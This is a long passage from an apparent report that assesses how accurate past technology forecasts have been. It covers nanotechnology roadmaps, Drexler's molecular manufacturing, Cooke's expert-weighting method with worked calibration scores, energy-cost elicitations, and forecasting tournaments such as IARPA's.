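| Active nanostructures | Transistors, targeted drugs | About 2005 | On sale |
| Nanosystems | Three-dimensional networks, guided assembly | About 2010 | Mostly in laboratories; memory chips with stacked layers went on sale in 2013 |
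| Molecular nanosystems | Devices designed molecule by molecule | About 2015 | Mostly in laboratories; in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine made of designed proteins that assemble themselves |

The first two generations arrived roughly on time, but these were safe forecasts because nanoparticles were already in use and chip makers had published plans to shrink transistors below 100 nanometres. The later generations are harder to judge because the criterion for their arrival loosened over time. In 2006 the committee wrote of generations of products. In his 2012 talk, Roco dated the start of "industrial prototyping" and commercialisation, and gave the fourth generation a range of 2015 to 2020. By 2023 he was dating prototypes, and wrote that all four generations had appeared between 2000 and 2020.

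Prototypes are enough to support that claim. But in the same article, Roco says that after twenty years researchers had not fully met several goals, including general methods for designing materials and systems with chosen properties, because they lacked reliable tools for prediction. The fourth generation was supposed to involve designing molecular systems to order. The Korean vaccine shows that this is possible for some proteins, and it arrived about seven years after the original date.

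Roco's list of disappointments is useful because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Quantum computing had progressed more slowly than he expected in 2000, and only about 30% of the public had heard of nanotechnology despite years of outreach. He also lists developments that went better than expected, including graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and the continued shrinking of transistors, which many had doubted. Nobody had predicted graphene's isolation in 2004, and by 2020 it was the most common topic in the world's nanotechnology papers.

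### Machines that build atom by atom

For many people, nanotechnology first meant molecular manufacturing, a more radical idea than coatings and chips. Tiny machines would build objects atom by atom, holding reactive molecules and pressing them into place. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and argued in a technical book in 1992 that such machines broke no physical law and could work quickly and cheaply.

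In 2003 Congress asked the National Research Council to judge whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The committee decided to consider Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing as well, and held a workshop in February 2005. Don Eigler of IBM, who had spelled out the company's initials with single atoms in 1989, called molecular manufacturing "fantasy" (Keiper 2005, *Molecules, machines and miracles*). Another participant, David Berube, guessed that it would take at least 50 years (Foresight Institute, *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*).

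The committee answered yes to Congress's question. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple sensors. But self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so it fails as products become more complicated. If each part goes wrong with probability *p*, a product with *n* parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one error in a thousand, about 90% of products with 100 parts would be perfect, but only 37% of those with 1,000 parts and fewer than one in 20,000 of those with 10,000. Living cells avoid this problem by sorting and checking parts as they go, and any machine of the kind Drexler proposed would need to do something similar.

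The National Research Council committee declined to forecast molecular manufacturing. It accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps in a laboratory. It concluded that the speed, error rate and energy efficiency such machines could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. It compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, a favorable comparison because a rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years later.

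Both sides could find something to like in the National Academies report. Drexler took it as agreement that the analysis rested on accepted science and that experiments deserved support. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Christine Peterson of Foresight, the institute she had founded with Drexler, called the report "quite good". She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had played a big part in it. But the experiments did not follow, and a few years later The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported that no money from the initiative had gone to them.

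The committee offered one calculation with a date. Chip factories in 2006 could make wires 90 nanometres wide, and if the smallest size kept halving every five years, industry would be working at the scale of atoms in about 40 years. The members warned that many unpredictable factors could change this. Twenty years of halving at that rate would have produced wires less than 6 nanometres wide. The narrowest wires on today's most advanced chips are roughly 10 to 12 nanometres wide, which is about three halvings instead of four, so the extrapolation has been somewhat too optimistic so far.

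### The 2007 roadmap and what followed

Drexler's supporters then tried to plan the technology's development themselves. Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories, and Foresight held a first meeting in San Francisco and workshops at three of those laboratories. The steering committee included Drexler and respected chemists such as Alivisatos and Fraser Stoddart. A family foundation and Sun Microsystems supplied most of the grants, and companies working on the technology, including Drexler's employer, gave direct support. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) recommended developing better microscope tips for placing atoms, larger DNA structures, stiffer artificial proteins, and a machine that could link molecules in a chosen order, as a cell's ribosome does.

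These were recommendations, mostly without dates. One sentence comes close to a forecast, with the claim that keeping up with Moore's law would require atomic precision, "probably in the next 15 years or less". Chip makers were still shrinking transistors without it in 2022. Some layers in a modern chip are only a few atoms thick, but factories do not place individual atoms in a chosen pattern.

Researchers have since built simple versions of much of what the roadmap called for:

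- In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor whose working part was one phosphorus atom, placed with a scanning microscope. In 2022 the same group built a small circuit with this method.
- In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a molecular machine that travels along a track and joins amino acids in the order it meets them. It takes hours to add each one, whereas a ribosome adds several a second.
- By 2017 researchers could make self-assembling DNA structures as large as some viruses.
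- In 2022 Zyvex Labs, one of the roadmap's sponsors, began selling a machine that draws lines less than a nanometre wide on silicon. It is far too slow for a chip factory.

Stoddart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, and David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing new proteins, so the roadmap's participants chose promising directions. But few of these advances came from people trying to build Drexler's factories. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid the idea little explicit attention, although the fields that might make it possible were active. As of December 2026, nobody has built a machine that makes even a visible object atom by atom. The committee's refusal to predict the limits still looks sensible, but it also meant the committee could not be proved wrong, and it left officials with no estimate of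 when to revisit the question.

### Outside views from RAND and the Royal Society

RAND was more cautious about nanotechnology than the initiative's supporters. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government, sponsored RAND's *The Global Technology Revolution* (2001) to inform its own report on the world in 2015. The researchers, who called their work a "quick foresight", thought that someone might reasonably develop a small-scale capability for molecular manufacturing within 15 years, but that large effects by 2015 were uncertain. The Manchester machine of 2013 might just qualify as a small-scale capability, and there have been no large effects. RAND's forecast was better than the supporters' forecasts, but it was also safer, because calling an effect uncertain fits either outcome, and intelligence analysts would have learned more from a probability.

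In 2003 the British government commissioned the Royal Society, the country's academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology. They published their consensus report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, in July 2004. The working group concluded that most nanotechnology posed no new risks. It was mainly concerned about nanoscale particles and tubes that were loose rather than fixed inside a product, because people could breathe them in or they could escape into the environment. It advised factories and laboratories to treat loose ones as hazardous, and regulators to treat the nanoscale form of a chemical as a new substance. It saw no evidence that self-replicating machines, a popular fear at the time, were possible in the foreseeable future.

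The working group singled out carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres shaped like asbestos fibres. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long, straight nanotubes injected into mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly causing cancer in people and found too little evidence to classify the rest. Nobody has documented widespread illness from manufactured nanoparticles, though illnesses like those from asbestos can take decades to appear. Precautions may also have helped prevent illness. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanoscale ingredients since 2013 and chemical companies to submit specific safety data on nanoscale materials since 2020.

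The working group gave no probabilities, so nobody can score its calibration. But it named a material, a route into the body and a comparison that toxicologists could test on mice within a few years. The economic forecasters could have been as specific if they had listed which products to count before anyone added up the prices.

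## Structured expert elicitation, 1980s to 2021

In a structured elicitation, the organisers define each quantity before anyone estimates it, which would have prevented the argument over what to count in nanotechnology's trillion dollars. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known rule for combining the experts' answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists the rule's uses. European and American nuclear regulators adopted the rule for safety studies in the 1990s, and scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995.

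### Test questions, scores and weights

Cooke's classical model weights each expert by their answers to test questions from the same field as the questions the organisers need answered. The organisers need not know the answers to the test questions yet, provided they soon will. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking about vaccination rates a month before the only official report on them comes out.

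For each question, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. With 20 test questions, the intervals should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

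The calibration score measures how far the actual split is from the expected one. For *M* test questions, let *s*ₖ be the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ the expected share. The organisers calculate

*T* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where Σ means adding up the four intervals and ln is the natural logarithm. *T* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For an expert whose stated probabilities are right, *T* roughly follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance, read from that curve, of getting a *T* at least this large. Statisticians call such a chance a p-value. The table works it out for two experts who each answer 20 questions.

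| Interval | Expected share | Expert A: true answers | A: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | Expert B: true answers | B: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2773 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% to 50% value | 0.45 | 6 | −0.1216 | 10 | 0.0527 |
| 50% to 95% value | 0.45 | 6 | −0.1216 | 8 | −0.0471 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2773 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.3112 | | 0.0056 |
| *T* (40 × sum) | | | 12.4 | | 0.22 |
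| Calibration score | | | 0.006 | | 0.97 |

Expert A's ranges should have contained about 18 of the 20 true answers but contained only 12, so A was badly overconfident.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far an expert's probabilities are from an even spread over all the plausible answers. If the answer is a percentage, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.6.

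The organisers multiply each expert's calibration and information scores to get a weight, then scale the weights so that they add up to one. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose A's ranges were narrow enough for an information score of 2, and B scored 1. The products would be 0.012 and 0.97, so A would get about 1% of the weight, or none with a cutoff of 0.05. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more between experts.

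The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging the endpoints of the experts' ranges instead. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely to contain the value.

The calibration score is a rough measure. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions, except that one expert's middle value was exactly right four times. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the second interval. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, and recommend at least 15 test questions instead of the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested.

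### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on the test. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Counting every expert equally, the simple alternative to Cooke's weights, improves calibration a great deal because different people's errors partly cancel out. Researchers disagree about whether performance weights do better than equal weights.

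Organisers seldom learn the answers to their real questions, so researchers have to use the test questions to check the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from about 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening if the two were equally good. Performance weights typically scored 1.4 times as high as equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to both set and test the weights.

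Performance weights scored better overall than equal weights because their ranges were narrower. They were about twice as informative, but slightly worse calibrated. When Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The choice therefore depends partly on what the decision maker needs. Someone deciding how high to build a flood wall may care more about avoiding surprises than about a narrow range, and could reasonably prefer equal weights.

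Earlier checks had been less favourable to performance weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then found a clear advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

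Cooke objects that testing by leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin will land heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight. Leaving out one tails gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails then drops from 50% to 32%, and it is scored on the tails that was left out. The objection is sound, although the example doesn't show how large the bias is in real panels.

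Critics also argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to detect, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each of their 49 panels a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. In 20 of the panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. If experts differed only by luck, this would happen in two or three panels. They estimated that luck might be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

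This is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others at judging uncertainty. It would be stronger if it were independent, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews. He has put the data online, though, and in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2015) he complained that two of his critics had not used it.

The weights matter less when officials want only a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues report that the middle value of the performance-weighted forecast was 65% closer to the truth than a plain average of the experts' own middle values. This means the plain average's errors were 1.65 times as large, so the weighted forecast's errors were about 39% smaller. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already made the errors about 32% smaller, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. Most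 of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which needs no test questions.

Larger groups may not be more accurate. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts and found that averaging their best guesses was barely more accurate than picking one expert at random. A few enormous errors, including one by a factor of about 100 million, dominate that comparison, so it is weak evidence about accuracy on a typical question.

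### Discussing, then estimating again in private

Researchers at the University of Melbourne helped to develop the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), in which experts discuss their answers but are not asked to agree. Each expert first studies the questions and privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers, and the experts discuss their evidence and clear up differences in how they read the questions. Each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these using either equal weights or Cooke's weights.

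The experts can question each other directly, which a classic Delphi survey doesn't allow. They also don't have to settle on one answer, as they do in the Sheffield framework, so the final numbers still include minority views.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly assigned 76 volunteers to eight groups to test the method. They asked 14 questions about measurements that monitoring programmes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef would soon make, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef and the wind speed at another. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual participants' answers, and discussion improved both.

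Nobody has run a large experiment comparing IDEA, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's model. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, found little research on whether training experts helps or how much the facilitator affects the result. They knew of only one check on the accuracy of the Sheffield framework's agreed answers, and it involved three experts. They did find research showing that credentials and recommendations from colleagues, the usual grounds for choosing experts, don't predict good judgement.

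*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also applied IDEA to new technology. Participants proposed emerging issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The method can help a group decide what to watch, but a score for an issue's importance is not a forecast that anyone can check.

### Energy costs

The best checks on elicited technology forecasts come from energy, because costs are easy to define and researchers record them every year. In 2015 Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and colleagues surveyed 163 wind power specialists online. The specialists' median forecast, published in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), was that costs would fall by 24 to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. They gave a 10% chance to a fall of more than 40%.

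Costs fell much faster than that over the next five years. Wiser and colleagues surveyed specialists again in 2020 and published the results, with a review of the first survey's accuracy, in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). The new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half what the first survey had predicted for that year. The specialists had correctly predicted that costs would fall but badly underestimated how fast, even though they knew the industry well and wind turbines had a long history of falling costs.

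Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon published a broader comparison in the journal PNAS in 2021. They collected past elicitations about energy technologies, including solar panels, wind power and nuclear power, and checked them against actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts from the data available in earlier years, using two kinds of trend extrapolation. One assumes that costs fall at a steady rate over time, and the other that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

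The trend models did better than the experts. Their middle forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. Costs fell faster than both the experts and the models forecast for almost every technology, probably because government support and growing markets sped up progress across the sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests that they were still overconfident.

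A supporter of Cooke's model could reasonably object that these studies didn't weight experts by their answers to test questions. Cooke and colleagues insist that a questionnaire sent to many specialists is not structured expert judgement. But nobody has shown that performance weights would have made the expert forecasts of energy costs as accurate as extrapolation. The comparison also favours extrapolation, since these technologies had years of cost data to extend.

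### Medical forecasts from 2001

In 2001 a group at RAND made a rare attempt to put probabilities on inventions that did not yet exist. It assembled panels of clinicians and scientists to forecast treatments and tests for older people. The organisers reviewed the literature and listed possible innovations. At a one-day meeting, the panellists discussed each one and rated its chance of being in widespread use within 20 years, and the organisers took the median rating. In 2017 and 2018 new panels graded the forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. They judged 15 of 17 forecasts close to correct or correct in direction, and two wrong (Shekelle and Goldman 2018, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*). Three important innovations were missing from the list.

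The score of 15 out of 17 is generous. The new panels deliberately included some members of the old ones. Their rules also counted the forecast for an unlikely innovation as "close to correct" if the innovation hadn't arrived but researchers were still working on it. A few of the heart disease forecasts show how awkward it is to judge a probability as right or wrong.

| Innovation | Chance given in 2001 | Grade |
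|---|---|---|
| Magnetic resonance scans replace catheters for examining heart arteries | 100% | Not correct |
| Pacemakers or defibrillators control an irregular heartbeat | 50% | Not correct |
| Mechanical pumps as a permanent treatment for failing hearts | 50% | Close to correct |
| Animal organs for transplant | 1–3% | Directionally correct |

One event can't show whether a 50% forecast was right or wrong, yet the graders passed one such forecast and failed another. The forecast about animal organs deserved a better grade, because such transplants were far from widespread use by 2021. The first forecast was the panel's only serious mistake, because a probability of 100% allows no chance of being wrong.

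The Alzheimer's forecasts are easier to score. The panel gave three innovations a 40% chance and two a 30% chance, and none was in widespread use by 2021. The average Brier score is 0.13, better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for each. The panel's probabilities implied that one or two of the five would arrive. But if the five were independent, there was about an 11% chance that none would, so the result fits those probabilities fairly well. Many specialists were much more hopeful. Shekelle and Goldman quote a leading Alzheimer's researcher in 2000 who expected doctors to have several drugs that slowed the disease "shortly".

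Careful rating could not make up for the three innovations missing from the lists: brain scans that show the proteins linked to Alzheimer's, a way to replace heart valves through a catheter, and a pacemaker treatment that makes the heart's chambers beat together. Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the panels lacked the right people, because the Alzheimer's panel had no imaging specialist and the other panel had no cardiologist who worked with catheters.

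### Technologies without a history

The hardest part of applying Cooke's method to a technology that barely exists is finding good test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions asking for predictions in the same field that can be checked soon after the meeting. They consider unpublished facts from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring field, reasonable substitutes, and existing facts from a neighbouring field a last resort. For example, when a parasite began infecting an oyster species it had not been known to attack, the organisers had to ask about other combinations of parasite and oyster.

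For molecular manufacturing in 2005, the organisers could have set test questions about microscopes or protein chemistry. But an expert who answers those well may not judge the speed of an atom-by-atom factory well. Hanea and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill in one field carries over to a neighbouring one. Test questions also need answers within months, while the real question may concern an event decades away. The cross-validation studies don't address either problem, because they check the weights from some test questions only against other test questions.

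Expert weights can be unstable even on a well-studied subject. In a 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Weights for a panel on a new technology, with fewer and less relevant test questions, would probably be no more stable.

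In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), the engineer Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University discussed when to ask experts for numbers at all. He argued that elicitation is neither cheap nor a substitute for research, though officials may see it as both. He would use it only when the best available research still leaves officials knowing too little to make a timely decision. He also pointed out that some subjects have knowledgeable people but nobody whose knowledge supports a prediction.

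Morgan nevertheless preferred numbers to words. He described an exercise in which members of a US environmental advisory board gave the probabilities they attached to words such as "likely", and their answers differed by factors of a thousand or more. But where experts hold rival theories, he thought it could be better to show their answers separately than to combine them. In 2005 Don Eigler thought molecular manufacturing was fantasy and Eric Drexler was confident in it, so averaging their forecasts would have given officials one that neither man believed. Separate forecasts, with the reasons for each, would have shown officials which experiments might settle the disagreement.

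## Comparisons between methods and the first forecasting tournaments, 1967 to 2020

Researchers have graded old forecasts in bulk, tested small groups in laboratories, and held tournaments on questions they could settle within months. Nobody appears to have made the fairest comparison of forecasting methods, which would be to put the same questions about new technologies to a workshop, a Delphi panel, a weighted elicitation and a tournament, and check the answers twenty years later.

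### Old forecasts in bulk

The best-known check of a large set of technology forecasts covers the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale. As Muehlhauser describes it, 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that threshold.

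This pass mark was strict. If seven judges gave an item 2 and one gave it 3, the item failed with an average of 2.125. The scale also mixed accuracy with cleverness, since only a remarkable prediction could earn a 1, so 45% may understate the share that came true. But 45% is still a poor result given how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances from about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given each of the main hundred a better chance than 83%.

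The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The best-rated items included cheap high-capacity communication and widespread use of computers in business, both of which extended something that existed in 1967. The worst-rated included human hibernation and using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which the US government was testing at the time. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to a trend that forecasters could follow, since computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967.

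Albright checked one pair of forecasters, but Shannon Fye and colleagues compared methods across many sources for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, they could verify 310 forecasts. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. These rates understate the drop in accuracy, because the 30% rule that Mullins later reused gives a 20-year forecast a 12-year window and a five-year forecast only three years.

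Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2012. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Forecasts from numerical trends were again the most accurate, and six of the eight methods did better than random guesses. The team could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

These studies are the main evidence that experts are better at judging whether something will happen and quantitative methods at judging when. But the two were used on different sets of questions. Quantitative methods need past data, so people use them to forecast things that are already measured, such as the speed of a chip. Experts also forecast things that don't exist yet. Some of the difference in results is therefore probably due to the questions rather than the methods, and the studies cannot separate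 the two effects.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This was true of the whole collection, but forecasts within one field can all err in the same direction. Experts expected AI products and fusion power too early, and expected the cost of wind power to fall later than it did.

Mullins's 2018 study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead again found that trend analysis did better than expert opinion, but accuracy no longer depended on how far ahead the forecasts looked. Open Philanthropy, which sponsored the study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The 30% rule counts this forecast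 as a success, although the rise from 1972 to 2000 was about a fifth smaller than forecast.

Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 for military forecasts is far higher than the success rates Fye's team found. Kott and Perconti searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 and dropped those with few technical details or no clear date. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and technologies too secret to judge from open sources. The graders made 637 separate assessments, at least a year before the forecasts' deadline.

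Their rule for success was generous because it counted a system however long before 2020 it had appeared. One forecast, published in 2000, was that a tank munition would be laser-guided. Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s, so on a literal reading the forecast was already true. Like Japan's 70%, the 0.76 figure shows that experts seldom name things that never arrive, but it is little guide to timing.

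The difference between fields is more convincing. The average was 0.87 for the 38 forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology, and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Albright and Fye's team had also found that computing forecasts did best, though Fye's team could not explain why from their data. But experts in 1964 and 1973 were wrong by decades about when machines would understand language, where there was no steady trend to follow.

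Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 1981 study of mental health care, which their sources describe as a Delphi survey. The forecasters expected 9 of the 18 scenarios to happen within 30 years and the other 9 not to, and 13 of the 18 turned out as forecast. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The table shows how much the results depend on what the graders counted.

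| Check | Forecasts graded | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | An average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 from many sources | The event came within 30% of the forecast's span either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from five publications | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
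| The 1981 mental health study | 18 | The scenario happened, or failed to happen, as forecast | 72% |

These comparisons include few workshop reports. Mullins's 16 documents included one from an international energy workshop, but the researchers sorted forecasts by method, not by whether the experts had met. The National Research Council committee examined three forecasting systems that used workshops or standing panels. It judged them by their design, for example whether they updated quickly and drew on people outside the United States. One of them, Britain's Delta Scan, had collected the views of more than 250 experts through workshops, interviews and shared web pages. It forecast that radio tags would probably be widely used to track objects by 2015 and would put an end to mislaid belongings. Shops and warehouses do use the tags widely, but people still mislay their belongings.

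### Meetings, questionnaires and markets in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can compare methods on the same questions. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Face-to-face groups met and agreed on answers. Nominal groups estimated privately, talked, then estimated privately again, much as in the IDEA protocol. Delphi groups answered twice on computers, and saw each other's anonymous estimates and comments in between. Prediction market groups traded contracts with play money. Each contract's payout equaled the correct answer, so its final price served as the group's estimate.

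All the groups answered the same ten almanac questions. In one, they had to estimate the percentage of Americans who were 65 or over in 2000 (12.4%), given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for meetings. These differences could easily be due to chance. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two questions and worse on none, while markets were worse than meetings on three and better on none.

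Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists which methods would do best, and none expected meetings to beat any of the others. The other methods did beat meetings, but only slightly. In most cases interaction also added little to a plain average of the students' first private guesses, and only Delphi was significantly better than that average. The students liked nominal groups best and markets least. Those in the meetings enjoyed the process but had the least confidence in their group's answers.

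Earlier experiments also gave Delphi a modest advantage. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion and one in which it was less accurate. Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that had not tested numerical estimates, which left three studies favoring Delphi, one favoring discussion and two ties. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least three of four comparisons nearly a third of the time. A 1973 experiment found nominal groups more accurate than both meetings and Delphi, but later experiments found no difference.

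Whether discussion helps seems to depend on how it is organised. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed students in Zurich one another's estimates of facts about Switzerland. The estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues found that seeing others' estimates improved a group's average when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether it was good or bad.

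Discussion can improve estimates more than exchanging numbers alone. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants answered general knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. This fits the Great Barrier Reef study, in which private estimates improved after discussion. Discussion probably helps when people form their own view first, explain their evidence, and aren't talking to a boss.

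These results don't transfer easily to new technology. Almanac questions already have known answers, and Graefe and Armstrong gave their students an earlier figure to start from. They cite evidence that how well people judge their own uncertainty on general knowledge doesn't carry over to forecasting. The students also had no rank or career in the field to protect, and no special knowledge to contribute. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse among real experts, because social pressure would be stronger, and structured methods to do better where each person knows something different. Both predictions are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. A panel on a new technology may also share a mistaken assumption, as the biologists in GeneSweep did, which neither discussion nor anonymity will remove.

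### The intelligence agency's tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in forecasting real events. Five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions the intelligence agencies chose, on subjects from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. Each programme could recruit, train and combine forecasters as it liked. Tetlock and colleagues stress that the tournament measured the best performance a programme could achieve, whereas most research on judgement measures typical performance.

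The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers with Don Moore, won the contest. It recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments in which some worked alone and others in teams, and some received a short course in probability. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2016) reports that over three years the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. Teams were more accurate than individuals, and training combined with teamwork cut the overconfidence to about one point.

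The project also gained from the way it combined forecasts. Forecasting & Futurism (2015), an actuaries' newsletter, describes a formula that corrected for systematic bias and did better than a plain average. One such correction pushes the average away from 50%. If the average probability is *p*, a simple version replaces it with

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

so that 70% becomes about 84%. The reasoning is that if several people reach 70% from different pieces of evidence, someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. If they all read the same report, the correction only makes them overconfident. Experts on a technology that barely exists often depend on the same few experiments, so a formula tuned on world politics could do harm there.

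In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner say that the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. These margins are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, and a forum post, *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, reports an unsuccessful search for them. If beating the control group by 60% means having a Brier score 60% lower, a control group score of 0.25 would imply 0.10 for the project.

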